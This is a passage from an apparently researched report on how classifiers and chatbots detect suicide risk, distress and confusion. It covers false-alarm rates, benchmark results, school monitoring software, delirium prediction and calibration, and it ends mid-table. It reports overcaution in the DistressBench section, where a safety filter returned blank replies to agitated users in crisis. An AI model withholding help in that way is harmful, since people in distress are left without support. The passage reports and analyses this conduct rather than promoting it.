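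To make the extra false alarms less disruptive, the researchers propose an "emergency mode" in which a cautious detector runs separately from the chatbot. When the detector flags a conversation, the chatbot keeps supporting the user but follows stricter safety rules. A user flagged by mistake would lose little, which is a better reason for a low threshold than the hope of catching everyone who needs help.

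### What rarity does to an accurate filter

A high threshold can't rescue a costly action if too few of the flagged users are at risk. The Verily filter had a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992 on its first set of simulated messages. Its positive predictive value would be 72% if 2% of messages were crises. At 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, it would be:

(0.990 × 0.0015) / (0.990 × 0.0015 + 0.008 × 0.9985) = 16%

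The filter's results on its second, harder set of messages give much lower values.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Predictive value at 2% prevalence | Predictive value at 0.15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.990 and 0.992 (first set) | 72% | 16% |
| 0.982 and 0.859 (second set) | 12% | 1% |

Under the ratios in the first table, a 16% chance that a flagged user is at risk would justify a banner or a specialist's review, but not a message to a parent. The 16% is an average across flagged users. Those who score just above the threshold are less likely to be at risk than those who score far above it, so the case for even a banner or a review is weaker for them.

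More than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If 0.15% of them are at risk, a filter with the better pair of error rates that makes one decision per user each week would correctly flag about 1.5 million people and wrongly flag about 8 million. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take nearly 20,000 full-time staff. There could be more false alarms in practice, since most people send many messages and each one could be wrongly flagged.

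OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature avoids most of this load because it covers only adults who have named a contact, but that also limits who it can help. A person in crisis may find it difficult to set up, according to *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026).

### Recognising a crisis and responding to it

A correct flag helps only if the response is useful. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models respond when a user discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 English conversations, covering 23 kinds of situation. Of these, 299 had one user message and nearly all the others had three. For each conversation, a clinician edited and approved a list of six to 20 criteria for a good reply, such as naming a suitable crisis service, and weighted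 them by importance. A language model had drafted most of the lists, but clinicians rewrote 88.5% of the draft criteria and added 1,731 of their own.

The researchers tested 25 models from ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and ran each model three times. Three other language models judged whether the final reply in each conversation met the criteria. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Example answers written by the clinicians met 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the tested models, could see the criteria.

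| What the criteria asked for | Median model | Best model on this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give useful resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate the crisis | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were much better at avoiding harm than at taking helpful action. The low score for disclaimers matters less than it seems to, because the drafting software added a disclaimer criterion to every conversation, whether or not the situation called for one.

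In the result that drew most attention, models met every criterion for recognising distress in 36,337 conversations but missed at least one criterion about resources in 12,824 of them (35.3%). The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest. Nix and other journalists presented the finding as a failure to refer users to help, but the 35.3% also includes replies that give a crisis line and leave out a safety step the clinician wanted.

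Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete responses to find out what they contained.

| What the conversation offered | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service | 77.0% |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

If the sample is typical, models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations in which they fully recognised the distress (5.5% of 35.3%). The figure is about 6% if only the final reply counts. This is higher partly because some models gave a helpline number early and did not repeat it. A user could still scroll up to find it.

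A 2% failure rate is far less alarming than 35%, though it would still affect many people on a widely used chatbot. The 35.3% figure is still useful as a measure of incomplete advice. Rein and colleagues also cite a test by Bentley and colleagues, in which none of ten general-purpose models scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care.

DistressBench also found a safeguard that may have made matters worse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, accessed through a developer interface, returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a content filter. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic or the service relaying the messages ran the filter, and users of Anthropic's own app may never have encountered it.

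Blank responses were most common when users were becoming more agitated (34.2%) and rare in the category for suicide planning (0.8%). Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter responded to hostility more than to danger. The pattern is less clear when conversations are grouped by stage, since 17.8% of those in the planning stage drew blanks, compared with 2.4% of those in which the user was only contemplating harm. An agitated user who gets no answer is worse off than one who gets an imperfect answer, yet a test that counts every refusal as safe would have given the filter a perfect score. The newer Fable 5.1 returned blanks in only 1.7% of attempts.

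### When a hotline number is the wrong response

DistressBench penalises a model for leaving out resources that a clinician asked for. When Rein and colleagues showed models their own replies that failed a resource criterion alongside replies that met it, the models' responses explicitly defended the omission in 39.4% of cases. The test can't show whether this reflects poor judgement or a reasonable view that not every distressed person needs a referral in every reply.

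Some clinical practice supports caution about automatic referrals. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot that ends the conversation and displays a crisis number may not give adequate support. They distinguish telling someone to call 988 from a safety plan, which a clinician and patient write together to cover warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and how to put dangerous items out of reach. They also describe the "warm handoff", in which a provider connects a person directly to the next source of care. Research has found this more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety. A number alone may do little for people who avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation.

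A chatbot can also disengage without ending the conversation. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 US therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients in chats with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source language model. Each message introduced one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or a previous suicide attempt. In the 829 replies the therapists rated, the model became less likely to invite further discussion as the risk factors accumulated. Judd and colleagues warn that users may experience this as dismissal or abandonment and become less willing to seek help.

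That concern is reasonable, because asking people directly about suicide does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. But the number of risk factors rose with conversation length, so the model may have been responding to length instead of risk. The test also covered only one fairly small model, OLMo-2-32b, from April 2025.

A correct referral may accomplish little. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. She had discussed her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT for months without telling her parents, her best friend or her therapist how bad things were. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. The Ash audit would have counted a session with such a referral as a success. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins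 University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a trained person.

The case for referrals and the case against automatic hotline messages can often be reconciled. Saltz and Leibowicz object to giving users a hotline number instead of continuing the conversation, and the DistressBench criteria include compassion and de-escalation as well as resources. A chatbot can keep talking, ask about immediate danger and help the user reach a person. The harder cases involve users at low risk, such as someone recalling a crisis from years ago, for whom a hotline message may be irrelevant or feel dismissive.

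### From nine hours to ten minutes

Cerebral's detector sent flagged chat messages to crisis specialists for triage. Before the company introduced it, response times to chat messages averaged over nine hours. In October 2022, the median time between a patient sending a flagged message and a specialist triaging it was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Most of that time was spent waiting for the software, which ran every ten minutes, to post the message. Specialists then typically responded within a minute.

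The two figures measure slightly different things. Nine hours is an average, which a few very long waits can raise sharply, while the later figure is a median. If nine patients wait ten minutes and a tenth waits 90 hours, the median wait is ten minutes and the average is more than nine hours. The earlier figure may also include routine messages that could safely wait. The article's results section gives it as the response time to chat messages in general, and only the discussion section applies it to crises. The later figure measures the time until a specialist marks the flag as appropriate or not, which may be some time before anyone speaks to the patient.

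Even so, these differences can't easily explain a reduction from hours to minutes, and patients whose messages were flagged likely got attention much sooner. Swaminathan and colleagues also cite a cleaner comparison from Crisis Text Line, which found a smaller reduction. A classifier there cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three, and the 75th-percentile wait from 35 minutes to 11.

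Faster triage doesn't show that patients did better. The Cerebral study had no comparison group and did not measure suicide attempts, hospital admissions or emergency department visits. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest studying such outcomes in future. The figures also leave out patients the detector missed. In services that use flags to reorder a single queue, those patients could wait longer than before, because flagged messages move ahead of theirs.

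### What false alarms have cost students

The best-documented harms of false alarms come from American schools, where software scans students' accounts for signs of self-harm, violence, bullying and other problems. Developers usually keep the software's false-alarm rates private, but reporters obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle, one of the most widely used programs, sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to an Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. Gaggle says its trained staff remove false positives before contacting schools, according to the AI Incident Database, so these alerts had already passed a first check.

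If about one alert in three is justified, acting on all of them makes sense only when a miss is at least twice as bad as a false alarm. That is easily the case when a flag leads only to a quiet conversation with a counsellor. In *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times*, a counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, defended false alarms because they let her meet students she might not otherwise have known. But the alerts placed a large burden on students. About 10% of the district's students were the subject of an alert in one year, and about one in four at its arts school had messages that triggered one. One student there had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene.

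Other responses are much harder to justify on a one-in-three chance. The Morning Sun's *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students* reports that police arrested a 13-year-old girl after school software flagged an offensive joke she had made to classmates online. In Polk County, Florida, Gaggle flagged about 500 students over four years, and at least 72 children were arrested or involuntarily hospitalised, according to Futurism. Some of the 72 may have been in real danger, but the figures show how often a flag can lead to force. Futurism also reports that laws in states such as Florida and Tennessee require schools to tell the police when a student hints at violence, so schools can't always choose a milder response.

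Students can also lose privacy, whether or not the flag is correct. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, cites cases where monitoring revealed details of students' sexuality against their wishes. It also lists students flagged for visiting pages containing the text of Genesis or *Romeo and Juliet*. Reporters who requested records about school monitoring accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which Newsday says anyone with the link could read. In August 2025, Lawrence students sued their district over its use of Gaggle. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1213*, they allege that the software flagged art photographs as child pornography and that staff questioned students about harmless work.

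School software scans for many things besides distress, so its error rates can't be applied to a suicide classifier in a chatbot. But a person wrongly flagged by the classifier would face the same consequences if the chatbot's operator responded as a school does.

### Whether flags make people hide distress

People who know that a message may alert their parents or the police may stop writing such messages, though the evidence for this is indirect. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many users avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. Judd and colleagues note that people often turn to chatbots because using them feels private and free of stigma, and that experiences of stigma can lead people to conceal mental illness. Critics of the monitoring in Lawrence also warn of a chilling effect. None of this evidence measures how many people a particular flag deters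 from writing, and some may write more openly if they believe that someone will respond.

Concealment would be hard to detect in a classifier's published results. Suppose 1,000 at-risk users write openly about their distress and a classifier flags 900 of them. The company then starts notifying relatives, and 200 of the 1,000 stop mentioning how they feel. If the classifier still flags 90% of the other 800, it catches 720, or only 72% of all the at-risk users. An evaluator who reads the conversations would still report a sensitivity of 90%, because the 200 no longer look at risk.

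A company could measure this effect by introducing notifications for randomly chosen groups at different times and comparing how often users in each group disclose suicidal thoughts. It would also need a confidential survey, since disclosures could fall either because fewer people were suicidal or because fewer were willing to say so. If the notifications did make people less willing to disclose, the threshold for sending one should be higher, because each alert would put later warnings at risk.

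## Detecting confusion in patients, learners and equipment operators

Unlike someone who hides her distress, a confused person may not know that anything is wrong, so she may be unable to report it even if she would welcome help. "Confusion" also covers several states, and software that detects one may miss the others.

### Four meanings of "confusion"

Suppose a hospital sends a patient home with tablets to prevent blood clots. He could be confused in any of four ways.

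| State | Example | His answer to "Are you confused?" |
|---|---|---|
| Not understanding information | He can't follow the leaflet's explanation of what the tablets do | Probably yes |
| Being unsure what to do | He understands the leaflet but doesn't know whether to take a dose he missed | Probably yes |
| Misunderstanding without knowing it | He misread the label and takes twice the right dose | No |
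| Delirium | He doesn't know where he is and can't follow a conversation | Unreliable |

*Predicting ICU Delirium in Critically Ill COVID-19 Patients* describes delirium as an acute disturbance of attention, cognition and consciousness. Delirium is a medical condition that needs treatment, whereas a clear explanation may resolve some other kinds of confusion.

A patient who misreads the dose on a label without noticing won't report confusion, because he believes he understood it. His messages also show few signs of the mistake. If he asks a chatbot whether to take the tablets with food, his question looks the same as one from a patient who takes the right dose. Researchers who searched chat logs for users' false beliefs about an AI programming assistant had the same difficulty. According to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), they suspected many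 kinds of misconception but kept only eight that they could reliably recognise from users' wording. Even these had to be inferred, because the researchers had no access to what users believed.

A better check is to set a task that the person will fail if they have misunderstood. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) did this with simulated students. Five small language models tutored the students to correct their mistaken ideas. A language model that graded the dialogues counted 81.3% as successes, but the students solved a new problem of the same kind in only 42.1%. Real students may behave differently, but the gap suggests that judging understanding from how a conversation reads is unreliable.

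### Repeated and contradictory messages

Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, looked for two signs of difficulty in more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about health or finance. The first is repetition. A program marks a message as a repeat if its similarity to an earlier message from the same user reaches 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two messages with fewer than two content words in common score zero, so the program usually misses a user who asks the same question in different words. The second is an explicit complaint, such as "I don't get your answer", which a classifier detects. The researchers labelled the classifier's training messages, some of which a language model had written, and its average F1 on a held-out tenth was 0.97.

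That is a good score for recognising complaints, but the reference standard was the wording of a message, not what the user had understood. The study did not ask users whether they were confused, so anyone who gave up silently counts as having had no difficulty. It therefore gives no false-negative rate for confusion, and it describes the two signs as indicators of difficulty, not direct measures. Repetition can also cause false alarms, since people sometimes restate a request that the software has understood.

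Contradictions are another possible sign of confusion. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) gives the example of a user who plans a trip with his wife and children, then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. Sixteen language models had to sort such messages into normal requests, open changes of plan and unacknowledged conflicts. People had labelled every conversation in advance, so the test could count the conflicts that the models missed. The models recognised an average of 25% of the conflicts, and the best recognised 53%. But the scores appear to rest on only 60 conflicts, and a contradiction isn't always a sign of confusion, since the father in the example may have found a babysitter.

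Software can also look for misunderstandings between two people. In *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, found most of the misunderstandings that annotators had marked in meeting transcripts. The researchers couldn't count its false alarms, because it often reported one misunderstanding in a long passage where the annotators had marked several. They warn against generalising from such a small dataset.

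### Clicks, eye movements, faces and voices

People reading charts or using equipment may write nothing. In *Predicting Confusion in Information Visualization from Eye Tracking and Interaction Data* (2016), Lallé, Conati and Carenini tried to detect confusion from eye movements and mouse use instead. The data came from 136 people who compared rental homes using ValueChart, an interactive display. Each did 40 short tasks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, their pupil size and their distance from the screen. Participants clicked a button labelled "I am confused" when they felt confused, which happened in 112 of the 5,440 tasks (2%).

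Sims and Conati (2020), in *A Neural Architecture for Detecting Confusion in Eye-tracking Data*, report that the classifier recognised 57% of the tasks with reported confusion and 91% of those without. Across all 5,440 tasks, those rates would give about 64 correct flags and 480 false alarms, so only 12% of flags would be correct. Sims and Conati trained a neural network on the same recordings and report a 49% improvement in detecting confusion, which would raise the 57% to about 85%. If the number of false alarms stayed the same, about 17% of flags would be correct.

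In *Predicting Confusion from Eye-Tracking Data with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), the reference standard was participants' own reports of confusion, made by clicking a button. Participants later watched replays to confirm their reports. Because the replays centred on moments when they had clicked, this check could remove mistaken reports but was poorly suited to finding missed ones. Someone who misread the chart without realising it counted as not confused, so the classifier's 43% miss rate covers only confusion that people noticed and reported.

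*Confusion prediction from eye-tracking data* identified confusion from records of people thinking aloud instead of from button presses. Accuracy was above 70% with eye movements alone and above 90% when the classifier also received each person's age and gender. That increase is suspicious because age and gender don't change from moment to moment, so they can't show when someone becomes confused. If the same people appeared in both the training and test data, though, age and gender could help the classifier recognise individuals who were often confused.

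Viewers usually label the facial expressions in a video. *ConfusionBench* found that such labels can be plainly wrong. Some emotion researchers avoid this problem by filming actors, whose intended emotion they know in advance, but a classifier may then learn how actors perform confusion. Voice recordings need labels too, and listeners can misjudge a tone as easily as viewers misjudge a face. Neither the face nor the voice is likely to reveal a misunderstanding that the person hasn't noticed, because they don't feel confused. European Union law restricts software that infers emotions at work and in schools.

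### Delirium and the bedside check

Delirium has a stronger reference standard because a trained assessor can examine the patient. In the Confusion Assessment Method (CAM), the assessor looks for a sudden or fluctuating change in mental state, poor attention, disorganised thinking and an altered level of consciousness. *Sepsis-associated encephalopathy*, a medical review, reports that the CAM has a sensitivity of 94–100% and a specificity of 90–95%. The intensive care version, which also works for patients who can't speak, has a sensitivity of only 41–53%. A study that uses this version as its reference standard may count an automated system's correct flag as a false alarm when the assessor has missed the delirium.

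Most delirium software estimates risk from hospital records, such as laboratory results, vital signs and medication. *Daily Automated Prediction of Delirium Risk in Hospitalized Patients* used the records of 23,006 patients to predict a positive result on the Confusion Assessment Method (CAM) within 24 hours. Models often perform worse at other hospitals. *Enhancing Delirium Prediction and Prevention in Elderly Patients Through Machine Learning-Based Analysis* cites a median AUC of about 0.85 in the developers' own tests and 0.75 in external validation. Few models have reached routine use, according to *Machine learning-based delirium prediction in surgical in-patients*.

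Mount Sinai Hospital in New York uses a machine learning model to identify patients at risk of delirium, and its results are among the best from live use. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scores patients aged 60 or over outside intensive care every day. It marks those who score at least 0.55 as high risk, and the hospital's delirium team examines them first. Over 13 months and 19,615 admissions, the model had a sensitivity of 83%, a specificity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 19%.

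The low specificity and predictive value mean many unnecessary examinations, but a bedside check is a small burden on the patient. The sensitivity is more doubtful, because the evaluation appears to have counted patients whom nobody examined as free of delirium, which is the verification bias described earlier. Only 3,031 admissions in that period included a CAM, and the team used the model's scores to choose whom to examine. The published rates imply about 540 cases of delirium among the 19,615 admissions, close to the 519 that the team found.

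The hospital's older records suggest how much this could matter. Before it had the model, the team gave every eligible patient one CAM.

| | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions with a CAM | 3,992 | 3,031 |
| Delirium found | 184 (4.6%) | 519 (17.1%) |
| Median hospital stay | 6.8 days | 13.1 days |

If 4.6% of the 19,615 admissions had involved delirium, there would have been about 900 cases. If all the extra cases were among patients the model had rated low risk, its sensitivity would be 48%. This shows how far the 83% depends on patients whom nobody examined, though it is not an estimate of the true figure, because the two groups of patients may differ. Giving the CAM to a random sample of low-risk patients would provide an estimate of how many cases the model misses.

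The model still seems useful, since the team found almost three times as many cases while examining patients in fewer admissions. Some of the increase may have other causes, because the later patients were sicker and stayed longer, and the study had no comparison group. The model also depends on staff noticing confusion. Its most important input was the record of how accurately patients answered questions about who and where they were and what day it was, followed by a score based on nurses' and doctors' notes.

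### Drowsy and distracted drivers

Software that monitors drivers mostly measures how drowsy they are or where they are looking. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets out how carmakers must test drowsiness warning systems, which infer drowsiness mainly from steering and lane position. In the standard test, at least ten people drive on a road or in a simulator and rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes on a nine-point scale. The system should warn them by the time they reach level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake".

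A drowsiness warning system can pass the regulatory test with an average sensitivity just above 40%, or 35% on an open road, so it may miss more than half of drowsy episodes. Drivers rate their own drowsiness whether or not a warning sounds, which allows the test to detect misses. But the counting rules are generous, because a warning counts as correct if the driver's rating just before or after it is 7 or more, while silence counts as a miss only if the rating reaches 8. The regulation requires carmakers to minimise errors but sets no minimum specificity, so a system that warned every driver would meet the numerical standard. A draft United Nations regulation presented in March 2026 is based on the same rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026).

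Distraction warnings, by contrast, must detect when the driver's visual attention is not on the driving, under rules published by the Council of the EU. Tests by Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, likewise record where the driver looks and when the car gives a warning (*Driver Monitoring Test Procedure*, 2026).

None of these tests for drowsiness and distraction measures confusion. A driver who wrongly believes the car will brake for her may be wide awake with her eyes on the road. A pilot who thinks the autopilot is holding altitude when the plane is descending may be looking at the correct display. The standards therefore give no false-negative rate for operators who misunderstand what their equipment is doing.

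### What patients leave out or get wrong

Medical chatbots have to cope with both missing facts and false beliefs. The clearest evidence comes from the randomised study mentioned earlier, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), in which language models gave better medical answers alone than with real users. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models from 2024, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

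When the models received the full scenario, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants identified one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, and did worse than those without a chatbot. Users left out facts the model needed, then missed or distrusted much of its output.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's first message lacked important facts. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. The study doesn't report how often the models detected missing facts or misunderstood advice, so the false-negative rates are unknown. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or worse. The models are now old, but a member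 of the research team writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer ones suggest the same problems remain.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) also used simulated patients, so its findings may not hold for real ones. It found that models diagnosed less accurately when a patient with the same illness had less education or spoke less fluently. Longer interviews barely helped, because most of the extra questions revealed little.

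False beliefs are harder to study because patients don't identify them as false. Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, took their reference standard from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions. If the clinician answered a different question from the one the patient had asked, the patient had probably assumed something false. For example, a person with a small lump under the arm asks about the best treatment for lymphoma. A language model searched 33,090 exchanges for such cases, and the final dataset contained 1,103.

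The researchers then gave the patients' questions to five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Even when the models addressed a false assumption, they often went on to answer as if it were true. In one case, a woman with diabetes and a red toe asked how to remove a splinter. GPT-5 warned her not to do it herself if the toe was getting worse, then gave her instructions. A test that checked only whether the model noticed the problem would have counted that answer as a success. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) also reports that some chatbots accepted patients' assumptions and gave advice without asking about their medical history.

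To check for missed cases, a physician working with Sambara and colleagues read 60 of the exchanges that the search had not selected and found one false assumption. The paper describes this as a false-negative rate under 2%, but the figure is the share of unselected exchanges that contained a false assumption, not the share of false assumptions that the search missed. If the same rate held across the roughly 32,000 unselected exchanges, the search would have missed about 530 cases and correctly found about 1,080, a miss rate of about a third. Because the sample contained only one miss, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%. This doesn't invalidate the chatbots' results, but the dataset may lack the kinds of false belief that are hardest to spot.

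### Whether chatbots ask for clarification

A chatbot that suspects confusion can ask the user to clarify. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether ten language models do this when a question has several meanings, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. They used 1,000 general-knowledge questions that human annotators had classified as ambiguous or not. Most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but when they had to answer, even the models that asked most often sought clarification in only about 5% of ambiguous cases.

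The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success at spotting ambiguous ones came from overusing the label. The researchers had also asked the models for a direct answer, which discourages questions. Someone who asks an ambiguous question about a film isn't necessarily confused. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date.

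Newer models did somewhat better in the test with contradictory requests. Wang, Zhu and Ning also let the 16 models reply freely, and another language model checked whether each reply pointed out the conflict. On average, 20% of replies did, and the best model reached 32%. Five models caught fewer conflicts when told to look for them in a classification task than when replying freely. GPT-5.5 had the largest drop, from 30% to 12%. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for this task outperformed Claude Opus 4.8, so at least some of the missed conflicts were detectable from the text.

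## Whether a model can judge the user's state and its own reliability

Many of the models that answered ambiguous questions without asking for clarification could recognise the ambiguity when researchers told them to look for it. A developer might similarly hope to detect distress by asking the model already talking with the user to look for signs of it.

A chatbot's judgement of a user's state is separate from its judgement of its own reliability. If a woman types that she can't see the point of waking up tomorrow, the chatbot may conclude that she is at risk and report, for instance, 90% confidence in that conclusion. A chatbot could be good at recognising risk and still give useless confidence figures. It could also mistake her message for ordinary tiredness and report 95% confidence, which would discourage anyone from checking.

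### Four ways to obtain a judgement

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in its judgment is to ask it. Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed 15 chatbots to choose one of four urgency levels for each psychiatric case and to rate their confidence. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, showed each model its own answer to a medical question and asked it to score its certainty from 0 to 100.

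Developers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking the model for it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If it must answer "A" for at risk or "B" for safe, a developer with access to these probabilities can see how likely each letter was. The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and count matching answers, with nine out of ten meaning 90% confidence.

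### How chatbots rate suicide risk

Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reviewed 11 studies published between 2021 and 2025. They concluded that chatbots agreed adequately with experts when suicide risk was very low or very high but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between.

That conclusion rests largely on a study by McBain and colleagues, which asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Experts had graded the questions from very low to very high risk. ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to the very-low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined to answer the very-high-risk ones. At the levels in between, a question's risk made no statistically significant difference to the chance of a direct answer.

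The study measured how chatbots handle questions, such as how many people die by suicide each year, not how they rate the danger to a particular person. Two studies in the review that tested such ratings found errors at the extremes too. In one, three chatbots underrated the most acute cases among veterans and overrated the least acute, and GPT-4o recommended hospital care for every veteran. In the other, an early version of ChatGPT consistently underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt. The review's summary therefore overstates chatbots' accuracy at the extremes, at least for these older models.

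Stamatis and colleagues put the same 30 questions to newer models. GPT-5 always answered very-low-risk questions directly, and the rate fell to about 90% for low-risk questions, 62% for medium-risk, 34% for high-risk and zero for very-high-risk. The earlier study did not find this gradual decline. GPT-5.1 did not show it either, answering high-risk questions directly more often (79%) than medium-risk ones (69%).

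When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked for urgency ratings, the middle was again the weak point.

| Correct urgency | Share of ratings that were correct |
|---|---|
| Routine care | 46.2% |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52.4% |
| Immediate assessment | 94.4% |

Four of the 15 chatbots got all 28 "within a week" cases wrong. Clinicians also agreed less about intermediate cases, but the chatbots still did worst on these cases when the researchers counted only those with a clear clinical consensus. Of the 786 wrong ratings, 763 were too urgent.

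The chatbots generally ranked the cases in a sensible order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. The researchers fitted a correction for each chatbot that shifted its ratings without changing their order. On reworded versions of the same cases, the correction improved accuracy without the chatbots missing more emergencies. So part of the problem is badly placed thresholds, which developers can adjust. However, the researchers did not test the correction on new cases.

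Rating a written case is also easier than noticing risk while conducting a conversation. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet case descriptions based on the experiences of 180 people. The models detected most of the risks and agreed substantially with people's own ratings of severity, although they had more difficulty with suicidality than with partner violence or substance misuse. The study provides little evidence about false alarms, because every description came from someone who had experienced such a problem. In an earlier study they cite, by contrast, a therapy chatbot called Amanda identified risk in only a minority of the cases where a human coder did. Vowels and colleagues used a separate model to detect risk in their own chatbot system.

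### Calibration

Calibration applies to stated confidence as well as to risk scores: of all the answers to which a model gives 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap. Evaluators sort the answers into *M* groups by stated confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

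Here *n* is the total number of answers, *n*ₘ is the number in group *m*, and the sum runs over all *M* groups. Suppose a model judges 100 messages.

| Stated confidence | Messages | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0 | 0 |

Boie and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) of 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best calibrated of six models on 2,000 medical exam questions. GPT-5 was close behind at 0.063, and GPT-4o was worst at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy (90.4%) but was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. Averaged across models, the ECE was about three times as high for social and preventive medicine (0.141) as for questions about skin (0.041), so a model with a low overall ECE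 can still be poorly calibrated in one subject. Exam questions also supply all the facts and have an agreed answer, which is often not true of a distressed user's message.

Boie and colleagues interpret an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. The formula doesn't support this, because it ignores whether the model's confidence is above or below its accuracy. For example, a model that states 80% confidence and is always right has an ECE of 0.20.

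*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In most of its test conditions, the model was always right but stated an average confidence of only 75–85%. The exception was a condition in which signs of Alzheimer-type decline competed with signs of depression. There the model was right in four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are very few, but they show how a model can seem underconfident on average and still be overconfident about an ambiguous case.

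Errors in the reference labels can also make a model look overconfident. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes general-knowledge answers that automatic scoring had wrongly marked as errors, such as "Hazell" instead of "James Hazell". Correcting the scoring raised measured accuracy by three to four percentage points and substantially improved apparent calibration. Labels for distress could cause the same problem, and they are much less certain than names.

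A low ECE is also easy to achieve when at-risk users are rare. If 1% of conversations involve an at-risk user, a model that labels every conversation safe with 99% confidence has an ECE of zero and misses every at-risk user.

### Errors that come with high confidence

*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* reports that four models gave confidence scores of 8 or more to 88–94% of their wrong answers. But the models gave such scores to nearly all their answers, right or wrong, so it is more useful to know how often a model is wrong when it gives a high score. The published counts allow a fairer comparison.

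| Model | Wrong among all 237 answers | Wrong among high-confidence answers |
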